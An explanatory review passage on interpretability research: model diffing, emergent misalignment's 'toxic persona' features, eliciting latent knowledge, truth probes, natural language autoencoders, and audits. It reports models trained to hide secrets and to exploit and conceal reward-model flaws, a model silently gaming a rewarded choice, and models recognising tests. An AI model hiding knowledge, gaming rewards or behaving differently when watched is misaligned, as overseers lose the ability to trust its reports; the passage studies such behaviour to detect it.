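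To detect such false newcomers, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature explains the activations of the base model:

ratio = best multiple of the feature in the base model ÷ best multiple in the chat model

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The team computed the ratio for the part of the activation that the crosscoder rebuilt and for the part it missed. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, most of the 3,176 features that the original method labelled chat-only failed the check.

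The problem mostly disappeared when the team replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. The remaining chat-only features responded to inputs such as harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings. Adding the more chat-specific half of these features to the base model's activations closed 50% of the gap between its predictions and the chat model's over the first nine tokens of an answer. Adding the other half closed 6%. Over whole answers, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder did not capture contained at least as much of the chat behaviour as its features did.

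In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found another reason why exclusive features are hard to read. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so a crosscoder with too few entries learns an exclusive feature only if it covers several unrelated things. Setting aside some entries for shared features helped. In a comparison with a model trained to behave badly on a hidden cue, about 90% of the exclusive features then related to the behaviour the researchers expected.

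### Old characters behind new behaviour

A model fine-tuned only on insecure code may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, a phenomenon known as *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it with several kinds of bad advice. After training on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

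The team used an ordinary sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text. They ran it on the model before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on a set of 44 test questions. They then steered with each one and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest of these fires on speech by morally dubious characters and on role-playing jailbreaks. Adding this "toxic persona" direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

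Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training teaches a model many kinds of character. The model can then learn to give bad advice more easily by playing a bad character it has already learned, and it picks up that character's other habits too.

The feature's activity also rose early, when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. The tests detected misalignment only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. As in the addition network, an internal measure changed before the behaviour did, but again the researchers already knew what to look for. They acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case, with a known behaviour, a reliable way to grade it and only brief fine-tuning. Somewhat reassuringly, the toxic persona was still among the 100 features that rose most when the researchers ranked features using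 only the fine-tuning data.

Later work supports the claim that the character existed before the harmful fine-tuning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and steering with them raised misalignment to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text that matched the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) goes further by extracting the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning and comparing their effects with those of random directions.

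OpenAI's method in particular is limited because its dictionary is trained only on the original model. The dictionary can show that old features became more active, but it has no entry for a concept that fine-tuning created.

Crosscoders don't have this limitation, and researchers have begun using them on larger and less similar models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, with an 8-billion-parameter model from a different family. For another pair, it used the shared dictionary to translate a direction for flattery from one model to the other, and steering made both models flatter users in similar ways. For narrow fine-tuning, *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changed the loss to prioritise directions that differ between versions. In tests on ten models with 1 to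 9 billion parameters, this method found the features responsible for the new behaviour more reliably than ordinary dictionaries did, but only as reliably as methods that use no dictionary.

### New, moved or reused

Even the corrected crosscoder does not distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires on different texts, a limitation that Minder and colleagues say they cannot fix. Because a crosscoder defines a feature by when it fires, Cammarata's neuron that grew from "iy" to "do it yourself" would probably appear as one feature that fades and another that arises. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports changes of this kind in language models, where detectors for single word fragments were replaced by detectors for whole grammatical groups, even after accuracy had stopped improving.

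A running record of a model's concepts would therefore have to compare firing, direction and effect separately. A reasonable set of working rules might be:

| Change between two versions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The feature fires on the same texts but points in a new direction | An old concept has moved |
| The feature becomes more active on the same prompts | The model is using an old concept in new situations |
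| The feature still fires on most of its old texts and also on related new ones | An old concept has broadened |
| No probe on the old version can pick out the texts on which the feature fires | The concept is new |

The last rule needs a baseline. Garg's formula from the Othello case would work, with an untrained network as the floor and the new version as the ceiling. To find out whether the information could already affect the old version's behaviour, researchers have to steer that version too. The toxic persona passes this stricter test, because adding its direction to the original GPT-4o was enough to produce the bad behaviour.

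The record would also need to number features consistently. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes a simple method, which trains a dictionary of 256 features on the base model, freezes it, and applies it to every fine-tuning checkpoint on the same 115 neutral prompts. The numbering never changes, but a new concept can show up only as a rise in reconstruction error, so the record should include that error at every checkpoint. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, instead fine-tunes the old dictionary along with the model, which lets the features adapt.

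The memory and computation a crosscoder needs grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, which limits how closely researchers can follow training. Ge and colleagues covered the last 96,000 steps of Pythia's training with eight checkpoints, nearly 14,000 steps apart, so they could not have detected a feature that appeared and disappeared between two consecutive checkpoints.

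## A thought experiment about reading out what a model knows

Researchers could check what they read from Othello-GPT or the addition network because they already knew the board and the sum. But an AI system may work out facts that people have no way to check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to get such facts out of a model, and explained the problem with a story about a diamond.

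### A diamond on camera

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system relies on a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Many sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted video. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, and its predicted video would still look good.

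If the predictor gets that video right because it has worked out what the thief will do, its activations must somehow reflect the swap, and this information is its latent knowledge. Christiano and colleagues want people to be able to ask ordinary questions about it, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, so they add a second output to the network, a *reader* that answers questions using the predictor's activations. People train the reader on scenes so simple that they are sure of the answers, and hope it will also be right about scenes they can't follow.

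### Two readers with the same score

At least two readers would answer every training question correctly. The *honest reader*, which Christiano and colleagues call the "direct translator", translates the predictor's information about the room into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the actions, and computes what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reader: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
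|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft behind a fake screen, which later rips | The diamond, then a torn screen | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | The diamond | No | Yes |

The readers differ only in the last row, where the video fools people. That row can't appear in the training data with the right label, because the people labeling it would be fooled too. Training therefore doesn't favor the honest reader. If a perfect fake slips into the data, people will label it "yes", and training will then favor the human simulator, which reproduces their mistake. This seems to me the most ordinary danger in the argument, since it needs no unusual assumption about the network.

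Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using diagrams of how a model's training environment relates to its picture of the world. They show that in some circumstances developers can give a model an incentive to answer honestly by providing correct feedback during training, but in the vault, people can't give such feedback about the perfect fake.

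### When the model has no "diamond"

The honest reader has to translate the predictor's concepts into a person's, which can be easy. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" and "out of the country". The reader can go through the points until it finds the diamond and then pick the description that fits. Reading Othello-GPT required a translation about as simple, from "mine" and "yours" to black and white.

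A more capable predictor might model the room as atoms and contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, or it might use abstractions that people lack. Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy mismatches that people would not recognise as abstractions. An ontology is the set of things and categories that a person or a model uses to describe the world, and they call the search for the right correspondence between the model's ontology and a person's *ontology identification*.

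If the predictor's concepts differ from human ones, the honest reader has to translate between them for every question, which makes it longer and slower. The human simulator is unaffected because it uses only human concepts. So the more the predictor's concepts differ from ours, the more likely training is to find the human simulator first. The mismatch also prevents people from checking the reader's translations by inspecting the predictor's activations.

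### Two remedies

Christiano and colleagues work through possible solutions as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reader, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that training produces a bad reader.

One proposal for getting better labels is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer who checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reader that simulates the observer gets the question wrong, while the honest reader gets it right.

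The breaker responds with a reader that simulates a more thorough person, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reader also gets the operator's trick right, except when the predictor itself misses the trick, and then the honest reader fails too. Later the vault's AI finds an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows. The simulated person doesn't know it either, so the reader reports that the diamond is safe. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the breaker can reply that training a network may discover such facts using fewer resources than any process that also explains them to people.

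Another proposal leaves the labels alone and charges the reader for its work:

quantity to minimise = errors on the training questions + λ × computation used per answer

The human simulator has to reason through the whole scene as a person would. The honest reader can look up what the predictor has already worked out, which should take less computation, but the lookup can take more steps as the predictor grows. Suppose that simulating the person takes a million steps, and that the honest reader must consult one in every million of the predictor's variables. If the predictor has a billion variables, the honest reader needs only 1,000 steps, and the penalty on computation favours it. At ten trillion variables, it needs ten million steps, and the penalty favours the human simulator instead.

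The builder has a better reply here than in the first case, because a person's reasoning about a hard enough scene could take far more than a million steps, while the honest reader could reuse the predictor's work. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of training questions that would exploit this difference, and they left the question open.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is a newer proposal based on the same distinction. Developers vary the quality of oversight during training and tell the model how good it is each time, then at deployment ask the model to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. The breaker would presumably say that a model can satisfy every evaluator it met in training by simulating that evaluator, and that "ideal" could come to mean the best human judge instead of one who knows the truth.

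These counterexamples don't have to be likely. The researchers wanted a method that works however capable the model becomes, so they rejected any proposal that fails in even one possible world. The argument shows that good scores on questions people can answer don't guarantee an honest reader. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces a human simulator, or that no solution exists. In 2021, Christiano put the chance of a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the team wrote that it was no longer clear whether there was any fundamental difficulty.

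### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels cause the problem, perhaps researchers can do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without giving it any correct answers. They relied instead on logical consistency, since if "yes" is the true answer to a question, "no" is false.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for both and subtracts the average for all the "yes" texts from one and the average for all the "no" texts from the other, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and training minimises

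loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first part requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second penalises a probe that avoids contradiction by answering 0.5 to everything. For the question about cats, the loss would be:

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency part | Confidence part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
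| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The probe in the last row has the lowest loss, even though it rates "cats are not mammals" as true. The formula rewards a probe for giving true and false statements opposite ratings, regardless of which gets the higher one. Burns and colleagues scored each probe with its answers as given and again with them reversed, then kept the higher accuracy. They also describe a way to work out, in principle, which version is right without using labels.

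Across ten datasets and five models, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%, so the method closed about a quarter of the gap between them. Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one, to encourage the model to answer wrongly too. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. At least in this case, the activations still held the right answers when the output had become less reliable.

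### Bananas, sheds and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and the reverse for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, even though the probe detects mentions of animals rather than truth.

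The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can learn this one only if the model already has a direction for the combination of "mentions an animal" and "ends in yes", an exclusive-or like the one the early Othello probes failed on. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They asked whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, 50%. Many of them instead distinguished "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts with 100% accuracy. Others did not, although the probes differed only in the random numbers that training started from.

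In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, who was randomly assigned to think the review was positive or negative. The probes learned Alice's opinion. This is uncomfortably close to the human simulator, because the method found what somebody in the text believed rather than what the review said. With a model trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

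Plots of Chinchilla's activations show that the review's real sentiment was still present in both experiments, but less prominent than the distraction. The loss also added little to the method's effectiveness. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation from the original results that taking the direction along which the pairs differ most is 97% to 98% as effective as using the loss. I think the theorem and the experiments together refute the claim that logical consistency picks out knowledge, but they leave open whether some other property does.

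### One truth or several

Labels solve the problem of bananas, but a probe trained on facts that people can check may not work elsewhere. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but they worked on only some of the existing tests of whether the model itself was being honest.

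Probes trained on sycophancy, where a model tells people what they want to hear, did not generalize to the five kinds of truth. Probes trained on what the study calls "expectation-inverted" lying usually ranked false statements above true ones, with an AUROC of about 0.28, which is worse than chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so a general direction for truth seems to exist, but a narrow set of examples may not be enough to find it.

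The study also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In the assistants, the directions for sycophancy and for the other kinds of truth were further apart. The training that makes a model useful therefore seems to make it harder for a reader trained on easy facts to detect sycophancy.

### Models with a known secret

Researchers can test whether a reader is honest only if they know what the model knows, so they have begun to plant the knowledge themselves. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying they knew it. One model hints at a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another obeys hidden instructions written in Base64, a simple code. A third gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

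A second, smaller language model then had to guess the secret using various tools. Some tools read the activations, for instance by converting those in a middle layer into the words they make most likely, or by listing the active features from a sparse autoencoder. These consistently improved the guesses. The best method in all three settings was to write the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret is", and let the model finish the sentence, which doesn't require looking inside the model. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study by the same team, tested only the secret word and found both approaches effective.

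I think the unfinished sentence worked because the concealment was shallow. The models had learned to refuse in one kind of exchange, and a different opening got around the refusal. A model that had learned to hide something over a long training run might not reveal it so easily, and reading its activations would then matter more.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a model to have an additional, honest persona that is activated by inserting a piece of text. The paper tests this on an Anthropic model that had been trained to exploit fictional flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it does so. The honest persona detected the exploitation with 96% accuracy. In many cases it also listed the specific tricks when activated in an empty conversation, without having been trained to do so. A pure human simulator should have failed at this, since an outside observer cannot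 know about the fictional flaws. According to the paper, some of the 96% may come from shortcuts, because another model wrote the training examples. That model could presumably describe only what it could see, which is the same labelling problem as in the vault example.

Planting a false belief in the model separates the readers even more clearly. If the model believes something false, an honest reader should report that belief, while a reader that reports what an informed person would conclude should contradict it. The hard part is getting the model to believe the falsehood. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implants false facts by training models on documents written for the purpose, and finds that it matters much more that the documents agree with one another and state the fact directly than that they look realistic.

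Researchers can also use beliefs that a model already has. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a test that keeps only multiple-choice questions the model answers the same way ten times out of ten, then adds a hint that makes it switch answers. The test discards responses that mention the source of the hint, so that nobody could identify the false answers from the text alone, and checks whether a probe ranks the false answers as more deceptive than the sincere ones. The study concludes that probes can detect deception that models don't put into words. One weakness of this test is that a hint can change what the model believes. The new answer is then sincere, but a probe that correctly identifies it as sincere is marked wrong.

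The results of these experiments are moderately encouraging about current models. The experiments all reproduce the situation in which people are fooled, but not the mismatch of concepts. People already have names for a secret word, a user's gender and a multiple-choice answer, and researchers can't easily plant a concept that they lack themselves. As a result, there is the least evidence about the case that worried Christiano and colleagues most.

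### From asking questions to estimating failures

Christiano now heads ARC. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview of 16 November, Patel (2026) summarises his view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The 50% figure from 2021 concerned a different question, whether a worst-case solution to one problem exists. Christiano also gives about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if development doesn't slow down. He describes a hope that AI systems will work out how to align their successors along the way. In 2021, he and his co-authors described this as what other people were counting on, and called a worst-case solution to their own problem ARC's "plan A".

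ARC's technical work has also changed. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), a personal account of that work, describes its central tool as an estimator that uses a model's weights to work out how often the model will fail, without running it on examples. Such an estimator is appealing because tests can miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a test of a million conversations would show nothing about 90% of the time, yet a billion conversations with the public would include about a hundred catastrophes. ARC has an estimator that beats sampling for simple networks with random weights. For trained networks, ARC plans to watch training, detect each piece of structure as it forms, and use it to improve the estimate.

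Of the ingredients Winer lists, the closest to a reader that answers questions is an optional tool for telling whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". In the vault, such a tool might detect that the camera shows a diamond for an unusual reason, without translating that reason into human terms. Another ingredient is a mathematically defined function that scores the model's outputs, or states of the world, as good or bad. To write a function that counts "the diamond is gone" as a failure, somebody again needs to know what the model has in place of our concept of a diamond.

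## Translating activations into sentences

Researchers knew what to ask in the tests with planted secrets, but a real investigation often starts with odd behaviour and no good question to ask about it. Some researchers have therefore trained language models, called *verbalizers*, to read another model's activations and describe them in ordinary sentences. The characteristic failure of verbalizers is *confabulation*, a fluent but false description of an activation.

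### Questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the oracle's prompt contains a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers scale the activations they want to read to the size of those already at the placeholders, then add them there.

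The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third kind, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after those the activations came from. Researchers can make examples of this kind from any text.

Karvonen and colleagues tried the oracles on the secret-keeping models from the previous section, although the oracles' training had included no activations from modified models. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. For the instructions hidden in Base64, it scored 59% against 52%. But the oracles are often wrong, and they answer even when they have little evidence because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

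The answers used in training all come from something researchers can check, usually the text itself. The people guarding the diamond had the same limitation, since they could label only the scenes they understood. A question also gives the oracle a hint about what to say, whether or not the activation contains that information.

### A round trip through English

A method published in May 2026 needs neither questions nor labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the sparse autoencoder's list of feature strengths with a few short paragraphs of English. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, uses three copies of the model under study:

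1. The target model stays frozen. It processes a text, and the researchers take one activation h from a layer, usually about two thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer receives h in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a description.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads the description and outputs its best guess at the activation, ĥ.

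The reconstructor never sees h or the original text. Training tries to make the guess as close as possible:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives a squared error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 70% of the variance.

This training can't start with plain copies of the model, because they produce nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a *warm start*. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five things that would most help a language model predict what comes next. For a text that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", one item is that the name of the Joseon dynasty is unfinished. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the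 cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. At this stage the NLA explained about 30% to 40% of the variance.

Reinforcement learning does the rest. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each earns a reward:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Suppose three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Their average reward is −0.4, so the update makes the first description more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor takes an ordinary training step on the same descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer's writing drifts from what it was after the warm start. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds about the same amount to the variance explained, which ended between 0.6 and 0.8 for the Claude NLAs.

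The loss doesn't require readable English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. To check for hidden codes in the finished NLAs, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' meaning.

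### A rhyme and a language

Earlier work at Anthropic found that Claude plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description at the line break mentions a rabbit before Claude has written any of the second line.

To test whether this plan affects the poem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered with the difference:

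Δ = activation from edited text − activation from original text

new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the steering strength. When it was high enough, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that compared the hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the team replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change.

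Adding a "mouse" direction might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, with no plan involved. A second experiment makes this less of a worry. The team asked Claude for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered Claude with the difference between the two versions, odd answers became more common, even though the edit named no number. The behaviour is fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

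Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such edits show a causal link between the activation and the choice. They object to calling the activation a belief, because a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency towards certain outputs, would respond to the steering in the same way.

The other case concerned a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to the user as Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations, each with Claude switching to a different language. Mentions of the language Claude switched to appeared long before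 the switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

This suggested that Claude had learned to look for a user's "real" native language. The team suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the replies in the original language, and they found such examples. Retraining without them would be the strongest test of whether they caused the behavior. Still, the NLA led the team to a specific, correct prediction about training data that the NLA had no access to. It's hard to think of a question an investigator could have asked an activation oracle that would have led to the same prediction.

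### Awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they might also recognise one without saying so. The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers. The NLA found signs that Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, though Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. In real claude.ai conversations, which users had agreed to let Anthropic train on, it was below 1%.

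To get these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Claude's side of each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then judged every description. Its judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they had graded by hand. A transcript counted if at least one of its 50 descriptions was judged positive. If the descriptions were independent, a rate of only 0.6% per description would produce the 26%. So the 26% doesn't measure how sure Claude was that it was being tested, or how much of the time it suspected this.

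Nobody can directly observe whether Claude suspects it is being tested, so the team changed things that should affect that suspicion. Steering Claude towards awareness of testing raised the measured rate of suspicion on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away from it lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, an exam question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

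Šekrst and Geld reply that all these changes would also affect a representation of something simpler, such as artificial prompts or the usual format of a benchmark. This is a serious objection, especially to the SWE-bench figure, because the judge counted phrases like "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. A model can recognise the style of a familiar problem set without concluding anything about its own situation. Real conversations that look like benchmark problems, such as students pasting in exam questions, would make a better comparison than ordinary traffic. The comparisons did include real requests that Anthropic had flagged as harmful, whose content resembles that of safety tests, but these don't necessarily have the format of a benchmark.

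The measure also misses cases. In a scenario that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, Claude wrote about its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. The team recommends using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

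### An audit for a hidden motive

In the auditing game, an investigator has to find out why a model behaves strangely. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictitious research paper. The paper listed 52 flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target model to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

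The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could talk to the target and use various tools. To win, it had to show in its report that the target knew its habits as documented flaws of reward models, not just list the habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that the researchers had tuned on 22 reports and then left unchanged. Without access to the target's training data, investigators with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time. According to Anthropic, those without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

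In a typical successful case, the investigator got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions along the answer, and found one that connected the chocolate to known biases of reward models. NLAs mainly helped investigators find the reason behind the target's habits, which a sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reveal. They didn't help investigators find many more of the habits.

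The choice of layer gave the NLA an important advantage. The team read from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had already found a feature for biases of reward models. Sentences from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not the motive. An investigator of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The NLA's value also depended on which training data investigators could search. When they had only the pre-training data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA raised their success rate when they had all of the training data and mostly searched the later stages.

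### What a good reconstruction rewards

Šekrst and Geld point out that an NLA's description can be false and still allow a successful reconstruction, because it only needs to contain enough information to pick out the activation. For example, if the verbalizer names the same king whenever a text concerns Korean history, the reconstructor can learn to treat the king's name as meaning "Korean history". Neither then loses reward when the text mentions no king.

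Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found roughly this kind of confabulation. Their NLA described a text on Korean historical records as mentioning a chronicle that didn't appear in it. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs on three smaller open models and got a worse result. False and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The researchers also checked the four NLAs Anthropic released for open models. For each one, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims.

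These descriptions are still informative. Another language model that saw only a description from one of the released NLAs could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one example, the source text gives a singer's stage name and is partway through his real one. The description correctly indicates that a real name is due but supplies several invented names. The 75% figure also needs some care, because Lek and colleagues checked the claims against the text, not the activation. A claim about what the model expects next could be true of the activation but have no support in the text so far.

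The warm start also affects how plausible an NLA's descriptions are. Lek and colleagues cite a replication from July 2026 that varied the plausibility of the starting descriptions. After training, the NLAs reconstructed activations about equally well, but their descriptions still differed in plausibility. Even with the normal warm start, plausibility declined during training. This replication is probably the clearest evidence that variance explained doesn't measure truth, so for the fifth test of tracking, 0.7 of the variance explained can't be read as 70% of the model's knowledge.

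Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, checked single claims in one of the released NLAs by changing each to a false alternative and leaving everything else alone:

dependence on a claim = reconstruction score with the claim − score with the claim changed

Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference. This is a lower bound, because the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Correcting for these misses would raise the figure to perhaps 7% or 8%. The comparison between general subjects and specific facts is more reliable. After correction for chance, a probe recovered the general subject from a single activation about 18% of the time and specific facts about 6% of the time. Many of the details were apparently never in the activation, so the verbalizer should have left them out.

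Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial texts whose content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer made some false statements that its own reconstructor relied on but that a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of. Paraphrasing would not necessarily expose such a code, because a good paraphrase preserves the false statements. Anthropic's French translations are therefore good evidence against codes in the choice of words, but weaker evidence against codes in the content.

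### Whose knowledge the sentences contain

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge of the world, so it may give a correct description while using little information from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem in two older methods: LatentQA, which activation oracles build on, and Patchscopes, which uses an untrained verbalizer. The benchmarks asked for facts such as the currency of a country named in the text. Llama 3.1 averaged 64% when given only the text and the question, without activations. LatentQA also averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. So these benchmarks can't show that a verbalizer gets anything from the activations beyond what is in the input text.

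The team then invented people with invented favourite foods, sports and countries, and controlled which of the two models had learned about them.

| Target model knows the facts | Verbalizer knows the facts | Correct answers, across methods and questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 15% to 47% |
| No | Yes | 12% to 50% |

The last row is the most damaging result. The target had no information about these people, so a faithful verbalizer should have had none to report, yet the verbalizer did about as well as when the target had the information. Some of the correct answers must be guesses, since each question in the enlarged set had at most ten possible answers, but a verbalizer that guesses is also failing to read the activation.

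Karvonen and colleagues had already responded to an earlier version of this work by testing their oracles on their own set of 100 invented people. The oracles had learned nothing about these people, and the text contained only a name. On open models, the oracles were about 14% accurate, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they reached 35%. Broader training therefore seems to let a verbalizer read some of the knowledge that only the target has, but in these tests it missed most of it.

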